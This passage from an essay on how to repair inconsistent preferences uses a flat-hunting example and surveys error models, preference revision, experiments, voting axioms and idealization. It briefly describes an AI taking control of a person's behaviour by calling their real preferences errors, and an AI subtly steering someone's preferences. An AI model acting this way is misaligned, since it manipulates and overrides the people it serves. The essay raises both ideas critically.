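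In the flats example, the ranking A-B-C with choices that are right 60% of the time gives every possible record the same probability as the reverse ranking, C-B-A, with choices that are right 40% of the time. Condorcet's model rules out the second explanation only because it assumes that choices are right more than 50% of the time.

The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make the true explanation the shortest. But changing how we measure simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider counting the program's running time as well as its length, and find that absurd explanations still do well. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would rule out the three explanations in the table, but a combination of two absurd explanations, each applied in half of all situations, could still meet this requirement.

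Observers therefore need beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is acting irrationally, so they must already share many of these assumptions.

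A weak assumption can rule out many explanations, so the theorem is less damaging than it may first appear. Few people would object to assuming that the flat-hunter is right more often than wrong. Cases are harder when every explanation is plausible. For example, A comes first in the most likely ranking if we assume the flat-hunter is equally accurate in every choice, but B can come first if we assume accuracy grows with the distance between options. The theorem implies that someone must choose between these assumptions on grounds other than behaviour.

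### What could tell us which choices are mistakes

One response is to look for evidence other than what people choose. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She might want to win money and call because her cards suggest that she will win. Or she might be attracted to Bob, want to lose to him, and call because his confident manner suggests that he has the better hand. Both explanations lead to the same action, but we could tell them apart if we could read her thoughts as we read a computer program, because her decision would depend on her cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second.

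For a real person, we would have to know what each pattern of brain activity means. We might instead watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions when we interpret her behaviour there.

Response times are easier to measure. Lu and Netzer mention a method that uses them to avoid assumptions about how random errors are distributed. But response times are also behaviour, and a suitable planner can reproduce them as easily as it reproduces choices. They help only if we assume faster choices show stronger preferences, though this seems safer than assuming every choice is equally accurate.

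Another response is to learn people's biases and preferences together. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier programs that infer what someone wants while also inferring how far ahead they plan or how heavily they discount the future. These programs need a list of possible biases, but a 2019 approach that Armstrong and Mindermann call "a promising first try" does not. It starts with a flexible planner that behaves like a rational person who makes random errors, then adjusts the planner to fit someone whose errors are systematic. Starting near rationality makes the reversed explanation unlikely, but it is a normative assumption, and people who disagree about what is rational would start from different planners.

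Economists have proposed corrections of this kind for medical decisions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes one for a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to survey questions about risky treatments. The method estimates how much the patient distorted probabilities and how much extra weight they gave to losses, removes both effects, and calculates which treatment the corrected preferences favour. This gives the doctor a usable answer, but only after someone has decided that giving losses extra weight is a bias, when the patient may have cared more about keeping the health they had than about improving it.

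Calling a choice a mistake can also justify overriding it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if an AI knows what someone wants, and the person pursues it imperfectly, the AI can achieve it more fully by taking control of their behaviour. They note that their framework has no concept of self-determination that would count against this. If the AI has wrongly classified real preferences as errors, it would override the person while appearing to help them.

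### Whether there is a true preference to find

Infante and colleagues object to the whole project, which they call preference purification. They argue that it pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent knows what it wants, but inattention, poor memory or weak self-control distorts its decisions. A repair is an attempt to work out what the inner agent would choose without those distortions. But nobody has explained how the inner agent forms its coherent preferences. Infante and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

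In one experiment, students put a value on a coffee mug. Some received the mug and said how much money they would sell it for, and others said how much money they would take instead of a mug. Each student would leave with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 for sellers and $3.12 for choosers. The difference seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers too little.

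In another experiment, workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to choose an unhealthy snack if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of the decision seems irrelevant to which snack is best, but that doesn't settle whether choosing the healthy or the unhealthy snack was the mistake.

Better reasoning may not show which of a person's inconsistent choices is a mistake. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They imagine a version of him called SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings but perfect attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that reason doesn't determine how much health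 and enjoyment should count. If so, he can follow his inclination and take whichever food is more prominent without making an error.

Infante and colleagues doubt that a fully rational person must have a settled preference, and argue that this requirement wouldn't help even if it held. To meet it, SuperReasoner would have to invent a preference, perhaps arbitrarily, and there is no reason to think that Joe had that preference all along.

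They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If a customer faced with complicated energy tariffs picks one that costs more for the same amount of energy, we can safely assume that the customer would rather pay less. We can compare that choice with an objective ranking of the tariffs by price, but no such ranking exists for mugs or snacks, or for the three flats taken as a whole.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. The paper argues that purification needs only the structural kind, so it doesn't have to assume a flawless reasoner inside each person. This seems to answer the psychological objection, since we can apply a standard of coherence to someone without supposing that part of them already meets it.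 But coherence alone doesn't determine which preferences to change. A person would be coherent if they valued the mug at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more cautious version. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden describe his view, satisfying someone's preferences is not what makes their life go well, but preferences are often good evidence of what does. So it makes sense to set aside preferences distorted by inattention or addiction, just as we would an unreliable measurement. Infante and colleagues acknowledged in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to him, that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticizing. His version is easier to defend because it doesn't require a complete inner ranking. He denies that sound reasoning always produces one, so some pairs of options may have no true order even after we remove every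 distorted choice.

The flat-hunter may be in that position. They could understand the rent, the noise and the commute perfectly and still have no settled view of how much each should count.

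## Asking the person to settle conflicts one at a time

If nobody else can tell which of the flat-hunter's choices should change, we could ask the flat-hunter. We would go through their judgements one at a time, and whenever two conflicted, the flat-hunter would decide what to change. Philosophers call a broader version of this process reflective equilibrium, in which people go back and forth between particular judgements and general principles, adjusting either until they all fit together.

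### How the order of questions picks a flat

The simplest version goes through the judgements in some order, keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept, and reverses any that is not.

This algorithm's result depends on the order in which it takes the comparisons. For the flats, it always overrules the last one, so it returns A-B-C when the last comparison is C over A, B-C-A when it is A over B, and C-A-B when it is B over C. If we shuffled the three questions, each flat would have a one in three chance of coming first, even though the margins are 6, 10 and 4. If the algorithm instead took the largest margin first, it would keep B over C and A over B and return A-B-C, as the fewest-changes repair does.

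The order of questions can matter even more in larger groups of options. Suppose a chain of preferences leads from every option in a group to every other, as "A over B, B over C" leads from A to C. Then for any option X in the group, some order of questions puts X above all the others. One such order starts with the comparisons in the shortest chains from X to each other option. These comparisons never conflict with one another. Any later judgement that places another option above X contradicts one of those chains, so the algorithm reverses it.

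Options outside the group are safe from this, so the damp flat D still comes last whatever the order.

The algorithm ignores even more evidence if it works through the 20 rounds instead of the majorities. The first round settles all three pairs, so the other 57 choices change nothing. With the rounds in random order, A would rank first 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, depending entirely on what was on the person's mind in the first round.

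### When the newest judgement wins

That algorithm favours older judgements, whereas theories of preference revision usually favour newer ones. They borrow from a theory of belief revision in which a person accepts the new information and gives up as little as possible of what they believed before.

Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give the example of Alice, who likes apples best, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and now prefers bananas to apples. She has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas, but it also follows from two chains of other preferences, one through pears and one through oranges. To break both chains, she has to give up at least two more preferences.

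Alechina and colleagues describe the first two of these solutions, and a third is equally small:

| Other preferences Alice gives up | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Pears over bananas, oranges over bananas | Bananas, apples, pears, oranges |
| Apples over pears, apples over oranges | Pears, oranges, bananas, apples |
| Apples over pears, oranges over bananas | Pears, bananas, apples, oranges |

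Alice's new favourite could therefore be bananas or pears. The algorithm that Alechina and colleagues propose always picks the solution in the first row, which makes bananas her favourite. This keeps the algorithm fast, but Alice learned only how bananas compare with apples, which does not imply that she should now prefer bananas to pears.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, study what could settle such a choice. Suppose the flat-hunter ranks the flats A-B-C-D and then comes to prefer C to A. Their method keeps the new preference and every old one outside the conflict, such as C over D. It then tries to restore the two disputed comparisons, A over B and B over C, starting with whichever matters more to the flat-hunter. If that is A over B, the result is C-A-B-D. If it is B over C, the result is B-C-A-D. If both matter equally, the method drops both and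 leaves B unranked against A and C.

The method therefore needs a ranking of the *comparisons*, a kind of higher-order preference. Haret and Wallner prove that any method that meets their conditions for rational revision behaves as if it used such a ranking. If the person has no view about which comparison matters more, the method's designer has in effect supplied one. Haret and Wallner want revisions to be coherent but do not try to say which revision is right.

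Giving priority to the newest judgement makes sense when it rests on new information, as Alice's does, but the flat-hunter's newest judgement may reflect only their latest mood. For the flats, favouring older judgements always produces a different ranking from favouring newer ones. If C over A comes last, favouring older judgements gives A-B-C, while favouring the newest gives either B-C-A or C-A-B. So even if everyone agrees on the order of the questions, someone still has to decide whether early or late answers take priority.

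### When one conflict affects another

We could avoid both rules by showing the person a whole cycle and asking which comparison to give up. Then no comparison gets priority because of when it came up. But if two cycles overlap, the order in which we show them can still matter.

Suppose the flat-hunter also considers flat E. They prefer A to E by a margin of 8, C to E by 12, and E to B by 14. Their preferences now contain two cycles of three flats, one with A, B and C, and one with B, C and E. Both include the preference for B over C, which has a margin of 10. Suppose also that they always give up the comparison with the smallest margin in the cycle they are looking at.

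If the person sees the cycle of A, B and C first, they give up their preference for C over A. The other cycle remains, so they then give up B over C, and their final ranking is A-C-E-B. If they see the cycle of B, C and E first, they give up B over C, which removes both cycles. They keep C over A, and their final ranking is C-A-E-B. The order in which they see the cycles changes their favourite from A to C, even though they follow the same rule both times.

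The second ranking is clearly the better repair. Once the person had dropped B over C, they no longer had any reason to give up C over A, and they could have discovered this by reviewing their earlier decisions. This is a good argument for reflecting more than once. Further reflection doesn't help with the original three flats, because restoring the dropped comparison would bring back the cycle whichever of the three rankings the person had reached.

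### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Real people may not follow any fixed rule, so several experiments have looked at what they do. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 people, mostly students. Participants first saw six standard rules of rational choice, including transitivity, as simple pictures. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose themselves, and their decision could affect how much money they won. They also saw the opposite of each rule. 83% accepted transitivity, while only 11% accepted its opposite, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer C to A.

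Participants then chose between lotteries, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity broke it. Whenever someone's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the experimenters displayed the choices and the rule side by side. The person could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing:

| Response | All six rules (468 violations) | Transitivity (41 violations) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% |
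| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% |
| Left the inconsistency | 37% | 17% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 12% |

People with cyclic choices therefore usually gave up a choice and rarely gave up transitivity, though 41 violations is a small sample. The result for all six rules together is less secure. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data, accounting for the fact that each person contributed several observations. They found that people changed their choices to fit a standard rule more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter says that someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it when one of the others is missing. They confirmed the result for this rule with 451 new participants, although the effects were smaller.

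People seem to want to remove cycles more than many other inconsistencies. This supports repairing cycles, but accepting transitivity gives no reason to prefer any one of the three rankings of the flats, because all three are transitive.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 students at Cornell University to make hypothetical retirement investments. They presented the same investments in several forms, then questioned participants about any inconsistencies. If someone's choices formed a cycle, the computer listed the options in it, and the person could rank them or tick a box refusing to. Settling one conflict could create another, so participants went through the process twice in each session.

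Most of the results come from 237 participants who returned for a second session two to four weeks later. They revised 72.9% of their cycles and 46.0% of their other inconsistencies. When the researchers asked about pairs of choices that were already consistent, participants changed them only 1.9% of the time, so being questioned was not enough by itself to make people change their answers. They may still have felt some pressure to revise the inconsistent pairs, because only for those did the screen point out a conflict.

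When participants resolved a conflict, they moved towards the riskier investment on average. Benjamin and colleagues' statistical model suggests that their attitudes to risk stayed the same and they made fewer errors in following them, though reflection could instead have made them more willing to take risks.

Some participants refused to rank the options in a cycle. In about 46% of these refusals, the person said they did not know which option they preferred, and in 14% they said ranking the options was too hard. In only 15% did they consider all the options equally good. Before making any choices in the first session, 54% of the returning participants had said they could imagine having circular preferences about some things.

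Time to think may help most when one option is clearly better. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) studied the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is worse than one option makes people more likely to choose that option. Given time and a reward for choosing well, people revised their first, fast choices. The effect fell to zero in one experiment and to about a third of its peak in another, but it remained large when the two main options had the same value. If the flat-hunter finds A, B and C about equally attractive overall, the way someone presents the flats may still influence their choice, even with more time.

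### When inconsistency costs money

Losing money gives people a stronger reason to reconsider. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, who studied preference reversals, recorded an interview with a student about two bets. The long shot gave him an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise lost him 150. The safe bet gave him a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise lost him 100. He chose the safe bet every time, but valued the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400.

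Lichtenstein pointed out the contradiction, but it didn't bother him. She then led him through some imaginary trades. He bought the long shot from her for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and sold her the safe bet for 401. He now had neither bet and was 149 points poorer, and he saw that she could repeat this indefinitely.

At that point he agreed that he might change something, but he could not find a change he believed in. He could lower his price for the long shot to 399, but he thought it was worth more than that and would be doing it only to "look rational". He could choose the long shot instead, but he would be happier playing the safe bet. The trades gave him a reason to change one of his answers but did not show which one was wrong. The average winnings don't settle it either. They are about 385 points for the long shot and 386 for the safe bet, which suggests his price of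 550 for the long shot was too high but gives almost no reason to prefer either bet.

Experiments suggest that people become more consistent under this sort of pressure. Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, reported fewer reversals in simple settings that resemble a market. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the improvement carries over to decisions made outside the market, even hypothetical ones. People stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they put on the lotteries.

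This may be evidence that people trust their choices more than their prices. In trades like Lichtenstein's, switching to the long shot would stop the losses equally well, so the losses alone do not determine which answer to change. But a person who has just lost money by paying 550 points for a bet has an obvious reason to offer less next time, whatever they think the bet is worth. Lowering the price could be a way to protect themselves, as it would have been for the student.

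### Whether another order would have led to another answer

The direct way to test for path dependence is to show people the same conflicts in different orders and compare the rankings they end up with. Nielsen and Rehbeck randomized the order of their questions, as did Benjamin and colleagues, but they did so to keep the order from biasing their overall results. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about how a different order would have affected one person's ranking.

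Some of that evidence concerns tiredness. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise their choices under a given rule, and 40% at their last. That difference could easily be due to chance. In another version, participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of letting a rule make it. This led them to accept more rules, so they faced more conflicts. The share they left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. Whether a person settles a conflict can therefore depend on when it comes up.

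Benjamin and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing where reflection leads. Each participant went through the process twice, weeks apart, with the questions in a new random order. If reflection uncovers a settled preference, people should give much the same answers at the end of both sessions.

| | Start of session | End of session |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of cycles, first session | 1.1 | 0.1 |
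| Average number of cycles, second session | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Choices that matched between sessions | 68.1% | 72.2% |

Participants removed most of their cycles in each session, but their choices in the two sessions became only slightly more alike. Many of the cycles had returned by the start of the second session. People can evidently become much more coherent without getting much closer to one stable set of preferences.

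Benjamin and colleagues interpret the rise in matching choices as a sign that people were moving towards the same preferences in both sessions. This is probably true to some extent, because the rise is too large to be chance. The remaining differences could also be reasonable, because most participants faced different sums of money in the second session, and a person can reasonably take a risk for one sum but not for another. Among those who faced the same sums, the share of matching choices was higher, but it rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%, so more than a fifth of their final choices still differed between sessions. Some of these participants may have changed their minds between sessions, and others may have answered carelessly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations from an effect of the order.

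### How much authority the person's answer has

The case for letting the person decide is strong, even if the process is imperfect. They have to live in the flat, and they may know things about their own priorities that no record of choices contains. By the end, they have also seen conflicts between their judgements that they may not have noticed when making them. Benjamin and colleagues argue on these grounds that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would want if they deliberated fully and made no errors in reasoning.

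But the questions may also change what the person wants. When participants in that experiment revised an inconsistent pair of choices, about 46% of the time they said they had made a mistake at first. Another 38% of the time they selected "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want." Benjamin and colleagues take this second answer to mean that the person had come to understand their preferences better. But people would probably give the same answer if the questions had given them a new preference.

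Some people may defer to the rule they are shown. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a follow-up with 500 people online, using a rule about lotteries called independence. Participants also took a test with questions that tempt people to give a quick, wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in only 17%. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. Low scorers might have had more mistakes to correct, or they might have assumed that the rule was more reliable than their own judgment. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that experiments of this kind all involve some sort of "education" or "preaching".

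*One-step hypothetical preferences*, an essay about how an AI could learn what someone wants, proposes limiting this influence by relying on first reactions. The AI would estimate how the person would answer each of many short questions if it were the first they heard, so no answer could affect a later one. The essay predicts that the answers would contradict one another anyway, because they depend on how and when someone asks. The AI would still need a way to resolve those contradictions. Relying on first reactions would also lose what people gain by thinking. The student with the two bets, for example, saw nothing wrong with his answers until Lichtenstein had taken his points.

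We have good reason to think most people want *some* repair, because they accept transitivity, reject its opposite, and usually revise their cycles when they notice them. How much authority their final ranking has depends on how they reached it. If the flat-hunter settled on A on three different days, after facing the conflicts in a different order each time, it would be hard to argue that the order of the questions had produced the answer. If they settled on a different flat each day, calling any one of them the flat they really want would mean ignoring their answers from the other two days.

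## Arguments that one repair is the right one

If the flat-hunter chooses a different flat each day, asking again will not show which repair to use, so people who defend a particular repair need another argument for it. They can claim that it is the only one to meet conditions every reasonable repair should meet, or that it changes the person's preferences least. They can also appeal to the person's wishes about their own preferences, or to what a better-informed version of the person would want. None of these arguments relies on a hidden true ranking, the assumption that caused major problems for the error models.

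### Conditions that only one method meets

The argument from axioms has two premises: any acceptable repair must meet certain conditions, and only one repair meets them all. Mathematicians have proved the second premise for various methods, each with its own list of conditions, so the hard part is showing that a repair *must* meet a given list.

H. P. Young and Arthur Levenglick published a proof of this kind for the Kemeny rule in 1978. If we treat each of the flat-hunter's rounds as a ballot, their conditions are:

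- Every round counts equally, and no option gets special treatment.
- If two sets of rounds have any best rankings in common, those are the best rankings for the two sets combined.
- If a best ranking puts X directly above Y, the majority does not prefer Y to X. If X and Y are exactly level, swapping them gives an equally good ranking.

Young had already published a proof for the Borda rule, which picks the option with the most rank points, in 1974. It is the only way of picking winners that meets these conditions:

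- Every round counts equally, and no option gets special treatment.
- If two sets of rounds have any winners in common, those are the winners for the two sets combined.
- If there is only one round, the option it ranks first wins.
- If every pair splits evenly, all the options tie.

Both lists of conditions look reasonable, but the Kemeny rule puts flat A first and the Borda rule puts flat B first. Each rule breaks a condition on the other's list. For example, the Borda ranking, B-A-C, puts B directly above A, although the person chose A over B 13 times out of 20.

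The Kemeny rule can put an option first in each of two sets of choices but not in the two sets combined. Suppose the flat-hunter goes through 11 more rounds, ranking the flats A-C-B in six and C-A-B in five. The rule puts A first in these rounds, as it did in the original 20. But over all 31 rounds, the flat-hunter chose C over A 17 times to 14, C over B 16 times to 15, and A over B 24 times to 7. These majorities form no cycle, so the Kemeny ranking is C-A-B.

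The rules still disagree if we set aside 15 of the original 20 rounds, five with each of the three orders. The flats' positions in those 15 rounds are symmetrical, so the rounds favour none of them, and each rule picks the same winner with or without them. That leaves three rounds of A-B-C and two of B-C-A. A beats both B and C by three rounds to two, so the Kemeny rule puts A first. B still has more points, 7 to A's 6, because B never comes last and A comes last twice.

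So the two rules disagree about the flats even after the cycle has gone. They differ on whether C's position should affect the choice between A and B, the question that Arrow's last condition raised about contexts. C's place between B and A in the noise rounds is at best weak evidence of a strong preference for B, so it gives the Borda rule little support. The Borda rule is also favoured by the person's need for one flat, not a ranking of three. That makes Young's condition about winners seem more relevant than the one about rankings, but it is hardly decisive.

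Both lists also start from the condition that every round counts equally. This is a matter of fairness among voters, but for one person it decides in advance how much money, noise and travel should count, which is what is in dispute. If we drop the condition, we can give travel extra weight and put C first without breaking the other conditions.

Apesteguia and Ballester's axioms for the swaps index describe a measure of how inconsistent someone is. The measure must be zero when a single ranking explains every choice, and it must treat all options alike. It must add up across the parts of a menu, so picking D from A, B, C and D must count as much as picking D over A and picking D from B, C and D together. Further technical conditions make the measure the lowest of several weighted counts. With menus of two, the swaps index is the same as Kemeny's count, so for the flats these axioms add no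 independent support for A.

The condition about menus is open to doubt. A person who grabs the wrong bottle from a long shelf has arguably made one slip, however many better bottles were on it, and the Houtman–Maks method would count it as one. Even if the swaps index measures inconsistency correctly, the argument also needs the premise that people's real preferences are the ones that make their choices look least inconsistent. Apesteguia and Ballester's proof about models of error could support that premise, but for the flats only if at least one of the majorities arose by chance.

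### Changing as little as possible

Another argument treats each of a person's existing preferences as worth keeping. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2011) defends the principle that someone is justified in keeping a preference that fits with their others until they have reasons to drop it that are at least as good as their reasons to keep it. Someone who has to restore consistency should therefore make no unnecessary changes.

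He gives three reasons. First, it takes effort to work out which preferences have to change, and old ones, such as appetites and addictions, are hard to get rid of. Second, preferences store the results of past thinking, which a person may no longer remember. Third, people rely on stable preferences for their sense of who they are and for their long-term plans.

If an AI carries out the repair, the effort of working out the changes hardly matters, but the other reasons still apply. They suggest giving up the preference that other things depend on least. Suppose the flat-hunter has already turned down a job because it was far from flat B. Dropping their preference for B over C would undermine that decision, while dropping C over A might affect nothing else. This is a good reason to keep B over C, but it comes from the person's plans and would not appear in a record of their choices between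 flats.

Grüne-Yanoff's main example is a diner who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After sampling the menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three rankings fit the new preference. Bangladeshi-Chinese-Afghan and Chinese-Afghan-Bangladeshi each reverse one of her other preferences, while Chinese-Bangladeshi-Afghan reverses both. The principle rules out the last ranking but leaves the other two tied, and they have different favourites.

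Even the ranking that reverses everything could be right. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, whatever made her prefer Chinese food to one may also be a reason to prefer it to the other. Grüne-Yanoff accepts this, because the principle protects a preference only when there is no reason to drop it, and the similarity gives her such a reason.

The larger problem is that "as little as possible" requires a way to measure change. Grüne-Yanoff compares three measures, using someone who ranks four equally spaced options A-B-C-D and then comes to prefer C to A. One counts the pairs whose order changes, another counts the options that need a new score, and the last adds up how far the scores move. The table shows four of the twelve possible rankings:

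| New ranking | Pairs reversed | Options given a new score | Total movement in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-A-B-D | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B-C-A-D | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C-B-A-D | 3 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B-C-D-A | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

If we count how many options get new scores, sending A to the bottom is as small a change as any, because only A's score changes. If we add up how far the options move, swapping A and C is as small a change as any. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count the pairs whose order changes, arguing that people find it more natural to think about their preferences as comparisons between pairs, and that how hard it is to revise them depends on how many comparisons change. That seems sensible, but it still leaves C-A-B-D and B-C-A-D tied.

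The same difficulty applies to the flats. The fewest-changes repair, HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry model each make the smallest change by their own measure, so someone who has not chosen a measure cannot use the principle to choose among them.

The principle works better when some preferences are only implied. Suppose one diner has compared Afghan food with Bangladeshi, and Bangladeshi with Chinese, but never Afghan with Chinese. She comes to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. She can accept both changes without giving up anything else, and her ranking becomes Chinese-Bangladeshi-Afghan. A second diner makes the same changes but also started with a definite preference for Afghan over Chinese. Her preferences now form a cycle, and two repairs are equally small. It therefore helps to know which comparisons a person has actually made, though this doesn't settle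 the flat-hunter's case, because she has made all three.

### Wishes about one's own preferences

Another argument appeals to higher-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, a person who cares a great deal about noise may wish that it bothered them less. On this argument, when someone's preferences conflict, their own view of how to settle the conflict should decide, and their higher-order preferences express that view. The right repair is then the one those preferences favour, even if an axiom implies a different one.

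One detailed proposal for AI builds on the one-step questions described earlier, which record people's first reactions to short hypothetical cases. Each reaction reveals a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in a single respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The AI would then build a utility function in stages:

1. It groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered.
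2. It puts the groups on a common scale and adds them together, giving stronger preferences more weight.
3. It raises or lowers those weights to reflect the person's higher-order preferences.
4. It adjusts the method itself if the person has views about that, such as wanting their values to be simple.

Higher-order preferences do not automatically take priority. A vague wish to live up to some formal code, for example, need not override a strong love for a particular person. This keeps a passing thought about one's character from having too much influence, but someone must then decide how much a wish of a given strength should change the weights.

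In the example of the flats, this decision determines which flat wins. With weights of 8 for money, 7 for noise and 5 for travel, B leads A by 22 points to 21. Suppose the person wishes that noise mattered less to them. If the AI cuts the weight on noise by 5%, B still wins, by 21.3 to 21. If it cuts the weight by 10%, A wins by 21 to 20.6. As with Giang's wish to value frivolity a little more, the person hasn't said exactly how much the weight should change.

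The proposal describes the utility function as something the AI constructs rather than discovers, and describes some of the choices involved as arbitrary. One is how to combine the groups of preferences. Adding them works for many preferences, but for preferences about what kind of person to be, the proposal suggests a formula that depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. A person who wants to be both honest and kind could then not make up for a complete lack of honesty with extra kindness.

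Higher-order preferences can also conflict. The flat-hunter might wish both that noise bothered them less and that they took their need for sleep more seriously. We could look for a third-order preference, such as a desire to trust whichever wish they have held longest, but that might conflict with another third-order preference. Most people probably run out of higher-order preferences quickly, because few have any view about how to rank their wishes about their wishes. The designer then has to choose a default rule to settle any conflicts that remain.

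Some higher-order preferences don't fit into levels. Someone might want all simple principles to count for less, which is itself a simple principle. The proposal requires each higher-order preference to concern only preferences at lower levels, and leaves cases like this unsolved.

The essay *Consistencies as meta-preferences* treats a person's desire to be consistent as only one preference about their own preferences among others, and argues that consistency doesn't determine how far to simplify what someone wants. An AI could simplify too little or too much and still reach a consistent result. If it simplified too little, it would treat every mood swing as a true preference. If it simplified too much, it might decide that friendship and food were both just sources of pleasure, and leave someone with no friends as long as they always ate well.

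A defender can reply that the proposal aims only for an adequate utility function, not a uniquely correct one. Strongly held preferences should survive any sensible way of combining them, so different methods should all avoid disasters. This is a reasonable defence of using the procedure, and in the flats example it would keep the person out of the damp flat D. But a defender who argues this way gives up the claim that higher-order preferences pick out one right repair, because A, B and C would all be adequate.

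People may also reject the result simply because a machine has told them what they want. One option discussed in the proposal is to involve the person in the construction, which might help. Another is to let the AI subtly steer the person's preferences towards a result that seems safe, but then the person's agreement would no longer be evidence that the repair was right.

### What a better-informed self would want

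Many philosophers have thought that what is good for someone depends on what they would want if they knew more. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces this idea from John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick to John Rawls and Peter Railton. He gives the example of someone who doesn't want pineapple but would love it if they tried it. Eating pineapple would benefit them.

One argument for a single right repair is that we should adopt the preferences a person would have if fully informed, provided those preferences are coherent. The reason given is that people's actual preferences can rest on ignorance and poor reasoning, and that a fully informed version of the same person would be free of both.

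The philosopher David Enoch questions the reason for idealizing. We put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the reading on the watch *made* it that time, new batteries would be pointless. Similarly, improving a person's judgement makes sense if there is an independent truth about what is good for them, but people who believe that desires determine what is good deny that there is one.

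Sobel replies that the idealized self does have something to get right, namely what each option would be like. If someone wants a thing because they have a false picture of it, their desire is not really for the thing as it is. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the person's palate between flavours and vary the order, so that each taste gives an accurate impression. They can do this without any idea of which flavour ought to win. This seems a good answer to Enoch, and it justifies correcting the flat-hunter's beliefs about rent, noise and travel times.

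Sobel himself had raised a different objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). He argued that the whole approach is unworkable because no single person could have an accurate impression of every life open to them. For example, to compare all the first kisses they might have, a person would have to experience many of them, but after one, none of the others could feel like a first. In 2009 he still thought that informed desires gave the most plausible account available, though he accepted that it faced serious objections like this one.

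Milder versions of the problem are common. Suppose the flat-hunter could spend a year in each of the three flats before deciding. After a year in noisy A, they might find B wonderfully peaceful, but after a year in C, they might mostly notice B's longer journey to work. The six possible orders could produce six idealized selves with different preferences. We could instead imagine three selves who each try one flat, but we would then have to choose weights again to combine their verdicts.

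An idealized self might also have tastes that don't suit the real person. Someone who had mastered advanced mathematics might love proving theorems, but that is no reason for a person without the training to try it. Railton avoids this problem by asking what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want, given the actual self's circumstances. This makes the informed self more like an adviser, although different informed selves could still give different advice.

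Like SuperReasoner with the cake and the fruit, the flat-hunter could know all the facts and still have no settled view of how much each concern should count. The idealization would then have to change more than the person's knowledge, perhaps by making them calmer, more imaginative or better at resolving conflicts.

Someone then has to choose which changes count as improvements. If we choose without consulting the person, we bring in our own values, for instance by assuming that people judge better when calm than when excited. If we consult the person as they are, their views about how to reflect may conflict or be mistaken. If we consult the idealized self, our reasoning is circular, like that of a group that plans to use the best voting method to decide which voting method is best.

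Requiring the idealized self to approve of the process that produced it does little to single out one repair. A month in a monastery might convince someone that silence is the best guide to what they want, while a month of parties might convince them that company is. Either way, they would approve of how they had spent the month.

A more modest approach is to improve the person in small steps, with each version approving the next. This works well for obvious problems such as exhaustion, but even an early step can shift the balance between a person's competing desires. Suppose the first step is a few weeks of good sleep, which lowers the flat-hunter's weight on noise from 7 to 6. B then has 20 points and A still has 21, so A takes the lead. The rested flat-hunter would then approve later steps while caring less about quiet. Nobody intended to favour money over noise, and better sleep seems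 neutral between them.

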